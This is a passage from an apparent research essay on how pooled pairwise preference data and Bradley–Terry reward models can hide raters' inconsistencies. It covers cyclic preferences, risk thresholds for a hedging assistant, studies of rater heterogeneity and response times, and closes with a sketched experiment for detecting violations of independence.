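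If individuals hold cyclic preferences, there may be no better reason to preserve the cycle. Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants usually changed their choices once they saw that these violated transitivity. A cycle could also come from pooling raters who judged helpfulness with raters who judged harmlessness, and the developer would then need to decide how to weigh the two standards. The pairwise model represents all three situations the same way.

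Comparing policies by their win rates can even create a violation of independence. The following is an original calculation. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one, and every rater has a consistent ranking. A policy that always writes X beats one that always writes Y in 67% of comparisons. Now let both policies write Z half the time. A response from the first policy beats one from the second in only

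¼ × (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 46%

of comparisons, where the four terms are for X against Y, X against Z, Z against Y, and Z against itself. The addition of Z has reversed the preference.

If expected-utility maximisers chose between the two mixtures themselves, two thirds would still choose the one containing X, since choice shares obey linearity. But the raters compare individual responses, one drawn separately from each policy, so they compare X with Z as well as with Y. The win rate therefore does not measure the share of people who prefer the first policy.

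### Caution that no rater expressed

Even when one set of scores fits the comparisons almost perfectly, a policy can't reliably use them to weigh risks. In another original calculation, error-free raters compare a full answer, a hedged answer and a refusal.

| Share of raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 54.1% | Full, hedged, refusal |
| 40.9% | Hedged, full, refusal |
| 0.9% | Full, refusal, hedged |
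| 4.1% | Refusal, hedged, full |

Raters prefer the full answer to the hedged one in 55% of comparisons, the hedged answer to the refusal in 95%, and the full answer to the refusal in 95.9%. The log-odds are 0.20, 2.94 and 3.15, and the first two add up to almost exactly the third. Scores of about 3.14 for the full answer, 2.94 for the hedged answer and 0 for the refusal therefore reproduce all three shares to within a tenth of a percentage point.

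Suppose an AI assistant can give the hedged answer immediately or start a long search. The search produces the full answer with probability p, and otherwise the assistant has to refuse. The expected score of searching is 3.14p, which exceeds the hedged answer's 2.94 only if p is above about 94%. A policy that maximises expected score will give the hedged answer even when the search has a 90% chance of success.

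No rater judged such a gamble. The largest group ranks the hedged answer between the other two, so each member has some threshold probability of success above which they would prefer the search. If the threshold is 10% for all of them and the chance of success is 50%, at least 55% of raters would want the assistant to search, but the policy would hedge. If the threshold is 99% for all of them and the chance of success is 95%, then 95% of raters would want the hedged answer, but the policy would search. The comparisons, and therefore the scores, are the same in both cases.

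The 94% threshold comes from the rates of disagreement. Raters are almost evenly divided between the full and hedged answers, so their scores are close, while nearly everyone ranks the refusal below both, so its score is much lower. If 75% preferred the full answer to the hedged one and 95% still preferred the hedged answer to the refusal, scores fitted to these two shares would lower the threshold to 73%. If every rater ranked the full answer first, the hedged answer second and the refusal last, no finite scores would fit best, because widening the gaps would always reduce the loss. With all pairs equally common and a standard penalty on large scores, the hedged answer would score exactly halfway between the other two, and the threshold would be 50% even if every rater required a 99% chance of success.

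A developer could defend the 94% figure by assuming that all raters share one utility function and make errors of the kind Bradley–Terry describes. The score gaps would then measure differences in expected utility, and the 45% who preferred the hedged answer to the full one would have made a mistake. In this example that assumption is false, because the raters disagree and make no errors, but the pooled comparisons would look the same if it were true.

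A pairwise model does not recover attitudes to risk either. The hedged answer wins 45% of choices against the full answer and 95% against the refusal, so its share against the result of the search is 0.95 − 0.5p. This share is above one half when p is below 90%. The threshold has moved from 94% to 90%, but it still depends on how many people prefer each answer.

Munos and colleagues give an example in which expected score and win rate rank two policies differently, even though Bradley–Terry fits exactly. One policy always writes a response with a score of 0.69. The other writes a response with a score of 0 two thirds of the time and one with a score of 2.20 the rest of the time. The second policy has the higher expected score, 0.73, but the first wins 50.5% of comparisons between them.

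### A good fit that describes nobody

In the search example, the fitted ranking at least belonged to the largest group of raters. A score can also fit well when no rater has a consistent ranking. In an invented example, raters compare three responses, and each rater's choices can vary when a comparison is repeated. The raters are split into two halves, and everyone within each half has the same choice probabilities.

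| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Second half | 30% | 30% | 93.5% |
| Pooled share | 60% | 60% | 69.25% |
| Predicted from scores | 60% | 60% | 69.23% |

Each person in the first half usually prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Each person in the second half usually prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Everyone's preferences form a cycle, but the two cycles run in opposite directions and largely cancel when pooled. Scores of 0.81 for X, 0.41 for Y and 0 for Z reproduce the pooled shares almost exactly. A developer who checked the fit would find nothing wrong and might conclude that the typical rater prefers X to Y and Y to Z, with some random error.

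Such an exact balance is unlikely in practice, for the same reason that opposite common ratio violations seldom cancel completely. But when raters compare only finished texts, violations of independence can stay hidden without any balance. All the raters could show the common ratio effect when choosing between money gambles and still have perfectly consistent preferences between answers.

One defence of reward models is that a developer needs a score that makes the assistant better, and an aggregate can do that even if no rater shares it. This defence works when the task resembles the data. If the fit is good, the score predicts how often a new rater from the same population will prefer one answer to another. The score can also help to choose among finished answers, because the Borda ranking favours broadly acceptable ones. However, Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that the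 ranking favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The defence applies similarly to public leaderboards of language models. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, fits the same formula. Its ranking can show which models tend to beat the opponents they have met, but the top model may not give users the highest average utility. The site also samples new and highly ranked models more often, so the matches don't meet the conditions of the Borda theorem.

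The score's usefulness in these tasks doesn't justify treating it as a measure of average welfare, since populations with very different utilities can produce the same comparisons. Its usefulness also doesn't justify using expected scores to decide which risks an assistant should take.

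## Data that can separate raters' own violations from effects of pooling

Very different groups of raters can produce the same pooled comparisons, so developers need extra information to tell those groups apart. If they know which answers came from the same rater, they can compare that rater's answers to matched questions and detect violations of independence. Most methods proposed for AI training instead assume that each rater is consistent and use the extra information to estimate a response's average utility.

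### Both questions to the same rater

The simplest change is to ask each rater both common ratio questions and keep the two answers together. Suppose 60% of a group choose A over B and 60% choose C over D. The group's answers could look like this:

| | Chooses C | Chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | 30% | 30% |
| Chooses B | 30% | 10% |

People who show the common ratio effect are in the top right cell, and those who show the reverse are in the bottom left. Together they make up 60% of the group. If everyone maximised expected utility without error, those two cells would be empty and the other two would hold 60% and 40% of the group, but the pooled shares would be the same.

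### The same questions again

The table counts inconsistent answers, some of which may be mistakes. Suppose 16% of a group choose A and D, 16% choose B and C, and the rest split evenly between the consistent patterns. Two different groups could produce this table. In one, nobody makes errors and 32% violate independence. In the other, everyone has expected-utility preferences, half for A and C and half for B and D, but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time.

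Asking both questions again distinguishes the two groups. In the group without errors, everyone who chose A and D the first time does so again. In the group with errors, only 16% of those who chose A and D do so again.

Repetition also allows a correction. Let w be the fraction of people whose two answers violate independence, and s the fraction who switch when they meet the same question again. If errors are independent and equally likely in both questions, then

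true fraction of violators = (w − s) / (1 − 2s).

A consistent person looks like a violator if exactly one of their two answers is a mistake. One mistake in two answers also makes someone switch on a repeated question, so the switching rate, s, directly measures the rate of false violations. If the observed violation rate, w, and s are both 32%, the true fraction of violators is zero. If w is 40%, the true fraction is 22% when s is 32% and 39% when s is 5%.

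If raters waver more over C and D than over A and B, the analyst should measure the two switching rates, s₁ and s₂, separately and replace s with ½ × (1 − √((1 − 2s₁)(1 − 2s₂))). With rates of 10% and 42%, this gives 32%. Using the simple average of the two rates, 26%, would raise the estimate from 22% to 29% when w is 40%.

This correction is an original calculation, and it is only approximate if error rates also differ from person to person. For the earlier group of 60% cautious and 40% bold people, it would give an estimate of 5% violators when there are none. People who repeat a remembered answer will also switch too rarely, which inflates the estimate.

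Raters of AI responses change their answers often enough for the correction to matter. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If raters changed their choices between gambles as often, a single round of questions could make about 32% of them look like violators even if none were.

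### Disagreement, wavering and indifference

Repeating questions also helps when raters compare ordinary responses. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show that measuring how often raters disagree with their own earlier answers lets researchers separate lasting differences between people from passing noise. Suppose raters split evenly between two responses, so two randomly chosen raters disagree half the time. If raters who judge the pair twice also change their answers half the time, the split is all noise. If they change their answers only 10% of the time, most of the split comes from lasting differences, which are measured by the gap between the two rates, here 40 percentage points.

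Repeated answers can't show whether a rater who keeps switching is making mistakes or finds the responses equally good and picks one at random. Telling these apart requires an interface that lets raters decline to choose. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, an analyst had to decide whether a situation called for averaging out noise, personalising the model or asking raters for more information. The analyst performed close to chance with anonymous forced choices, and reliably identified all three situations only when raters answered repeatedly and could decline to choose.

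### Joint choices across several gambles

Gul and Pesendorfer proved that if everyone maximises expected utility, only one distribution of preferences can produce a given full set of choice shares. A researcher could then infer individual preferences from many shares across several gambles, without linking each rater's choices. Lin shows that this inference can fail when people depart from expected utility.

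One of Lin's examples uses gambles over three prizes. Everyone agrees on which gambles are better than the middle prize, but there are two rules for ranking the gambles above that level and two for ranking those below it, numbered 1 and 2 in each case. In one population, half the people use rule 1 both above and below the middle prize, and half use rule 2 for both. In the other, half use rule 1 above and rule 2 below, and half use rule 2 above and rule 1 below.

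These populations produce identical choice shares on every menu. If a menu contains a gamble better than the middle prize, only the upper rule affects choices; otherwise, only the lower rule does. In both cases, half of each population follows rule 1 and half follows rule 2.

Each rater's choices on two pairs of gambles can distinguish the two populations. One pair comes from above the middle prize, where rule 1 favours the first gamble, and the other comes from below it, where rule 2 favours the first gamble. Nobody in the first population chooses the first gamble in both pairs, but half of the second population does.

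For weighted utility theory with three prizes, Lin proves that joint choices across three pairs are enough. In a triangle diagram with a prize at each corner, the lines joining gambles that a person finds equally good meet, when extended, at one point outside the triangle. Two pairs of equally good gambles locate that point, and the person's preference in a third pair shows which direction is better.

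The theorem assumes that the researcher knows the joint choices for every possible set of three pairs, which is more data than any experiment could collect. Less data is needed if everyone prefers a higher chance of a better prize, as people normally do with money. Ordinary choice shares then identify the distribution of weighted utility preferences.

Detecting violations takes much less data than identifying the whole distribution. Lin notes that it would be enough to offer the same people two gambles, and then the same two gambles each mixed with a third. This would expose violations even in a population where the shares choosing each gamble, taken separately for each pair, fit expected utility perfectly.

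### Rater types

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that a developer cannot recover the different types of rater from AI preference data if each rater makes only one comparison between two responses, however many raters there are. The result assumes that each rater scores a response by adding up its known features, using their own weights, and chooses with Bradley–Terry errors.

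For example, suppose half of raters like long answers and the other half like short ones equally strongly. Every comparison between two answers then splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length. Asking raters to pick their favourite from a short, a medium and a long answer distinguishes the two cases. Raters who don't care about length choose the medium answer a third of the time, while raters whose scores change by 3 with each step in length choose it less than 5% of the time.

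Chidambaram and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that it is enough for each rater to choose once from three or more responses. The responses must vary sufficiently in their features, raters' tastes must be unrelated to the responses they see, and extreme tastes must not be too common. Many varied two-way comparisons from each rater would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

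In practice, having users choose among three phrases instead of two improved predictions only modestly. The researchers simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Models predicted the opposed types' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when each user chose between two phrases, and with 58.4% accuracy for both types when each user chose among three. Models trained with the users' types known reached 76.0% and 77.3%.

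This method cannot count violations of expected utility, because it assumes that each rater has a consistent set of scores. An inconsistent rater would distort the estimated types.

### Average utility from linked answers

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer who wants average utility can partially correct direct preference optimization without knowing every rater's type. The correction uses two judgments from the same person, which show how much raters' preferences vary.

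Even with complete information about types, average utility and pooled choices can favor different options. In an invented example, three equally common types of rater compare X and Y. Two types each prefer X by 1.5 log-odds, and the third prefers Y by 4. Y has the higher average utility but wins only 45% of individual comparisons.

Suppose one rater of each type judges every pair. All three agree on Y 3.3% of the time and on X 1.2% of the time. The ratio is about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is 1, the sum of the three utility differences (4 − 1.5 − 1.5). The unanimous verdicts therefore favor the right response, but they make up less than 5% of the data.

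Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a large class of methods that train the policy directly. With more than three types and Bradley–Terry errors, any such method that is consistent, meaning it is certain to find the best policy with unlimited data, must ignore every case in which the types disagree. Consistency therefore conflicts with efficient use of data even when every type labels every pair. A developer can avoid this conflict by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this requires more training and storage.

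Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous method with a language model and three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model trained with this method agreed with the true average in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. But the researchers drew new judgments for each pair until all three types agreed, and the comparison does not account for how many judgments they discarded.

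Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what happens when each user compares the same two AI models several times on the same task. One of their methods converts a user's answers into an estimated utility difference. If the user picks Y in w out of d comparisons, the estimate is proportional to

H(w) − H(d − w), where H(w) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w and H(0) = 0.

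If each rater makes only one comparison, each contributes either 1 or −1, so the average reflects only the share of raters who chose each option. With more comparisons per rater, the method can distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. In the example with X and Y, each rater must give 14 answers before the method's expected result favours Y.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest gap in average utility, so each halving of the gap adds roughly a fixed number of repetitions. No method can do fundamentally better, because for any fixed number of repetitions, two populations can give identical results and still have opposite rankings by average utility.

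A randomised version keeps the average number of comparisons low by repeating each comparison only a few times for most users and many times for a few. In one set of simulations, it needed an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per user and task. The theory assumes that repeated answers are independent and that the size of people's errors is known and the same for everyone. A user who remembers their last answer would seem to have a stronger preference than they do.

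### Response times

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate average utility from one anonymous choice per rater and the time that choice took. They use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the two options. The evidence drifts towards the preferred option at a speed equal to the difference in utility, so strong preferences usually lead to fast choices. Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

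Their estimator gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time. Suppose the threshold is 1, so an indifferent rater takes one unit of time on average. A choice then has a weight of 3.0 if it takes a quarter of a unit, 1.0 if it takes half a unit and 0.16 if it takes a full unit. After two units, the weight is close to zero. The analyst adds the weights of choices for X, subtracts those for Y and divides by the number of raters. With enough data, the result is the average utility difference, whatever the distribution of preferences.

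The method assumes that all raters share the same threshold, although the analyst can estimate its value from the data. This assumption also supplies the common unit that choices alone cannot. If some raters are more careful than others, their slow answers look like weak preferences. Echenique and colleagues show that their basic estimate of the threshold then approaches the lowest threshold in the group. If that lowest threshold is 1, a rater with a threshold of 2 who answers after one unit of time gets a weight of 0.16 instead of 1.5.

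A developer can estimate separate thresholds for groups known to differ, such as raters who use different interfaces. Reading time is harder to handle. The researchers derive a correction for a fixed delay, but raters of AI responses read texts of different lengths at different speeds.

The researchers tested the response-time method on simulated data and on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller immediate payment and $10 later. In the simulations, the method's error kept falling as the sample grew, while the error of a Bradley–Terry fit levelled off. For the payment choices, the target was the average of preferences fitted to each participant separately. On a measure where 1 means the estimated preferences point in exactly the same direction as the target, the response-time method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices. The Bradley–Terry fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, so there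 was little room for improvement. None of the tests used AI responses, and standard preference datasets don't record response times.

Even with better averages, anonymous response times cannot show which raters violate independence, because they do not link a rater's choice between A and B to the same rater's choice between C and D.

### What preference datasets record

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined four datasets and found that two could not show whether different groups of raters give different answers.

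| Dataset | Rater information | Several raters per item |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Kept | Two crowdworkers and two experts |
| MT-Bench | Kept | On some items |
| PRISM | Kept | No |
| HelpSteer2 | Removed | Only combined scores published |

In MultiPref, the two experts who judged the same pair of responses disagreed 50.1% of the time. For 2,885 of the 10,461 pairs, the experts agreed among themselves and the crowdworkers agreed among themselves, but the two groups still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. Changing the panel between two questions is therefore risky with real raters too.

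Both groups nevertheless ranked the six AI models in the dataset identically. Jha warns against relying much on this agreement, because differences on individual pairs can average out in a short leaderboard. He estimates an 86% probability that changing the panel would move at least one model in a ten-model leaderboard. Reward models train on individual comparisons, so a change of panel may affect them more, although he did not test this.

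Measuring how much a rater wavers requires repeated judgments from that rater, since several raters judging one item only show disagreement between people. PRISM offers a rough substitute because its participants scored responses to many prompts, some of them similar. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because the prompts were not identical.

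Public voting sites collect few votes from each person. Aiyer and Shao cite 240,000 votes from 90,000 Chatbot Arena users, an average of fewer than three per user. A dataset with rater identities, overlap and repetition could be used to test the independence axiom only if it also included choices between gambles.

### A sketch of a minimal test

The following design is an untested sketch. Each rater submits a question that they want answered and reads sample answers to a similar question: a full answer, a hedged one and a refusal. The test continues with raters who rank the samples in that order, because someone who prefers the hedged answer to the full one has no reason to take a risk for the full one. These raters then choose between A and B, and between C and D:

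- A gives the hedged answer for certain.
- B gives the full answer with a probability of 80%, and otherwise a refusal.
- C gives the hedged answer with a probability of 25%, and otherwise a refusal.
- D gives the full answer with a probability of 20%, and otherwise a refusal.

Raters should not see the answers to their own question until they have made all their choices, since someone who has already read the full answer gains nothing by winning it. The experimenter then picks one of the rater's choices at random and carries it out. This gives raters a reason to choose carefully, but it works only if they treat each choice separately.

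Each rater answers both questions twice, in sessions several days apart, with the options in a different order. Raters can say they have no preference. The experimenter records each rater's identity and response times. Some raters, chosen at random, see a probability other than 80% in B, and D's probability is always a quarter of B's. The probabilities need to vary because, as with money gambles, violations may appear only when the choice is close.

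The analyst then compares the pooled shares with the corrected number of violators. If the shares for A and C match but the corrected number is well above zero, pooling has hidden the violations. If the shares differ but the corrected number is close to zero, random error probably created the gap. Suppose 400 eligible raters face the same probabilities, with an apparent violation rate of 40% and a switching rate of 32%. The corrected estimate would be that 22% of them are violators, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.
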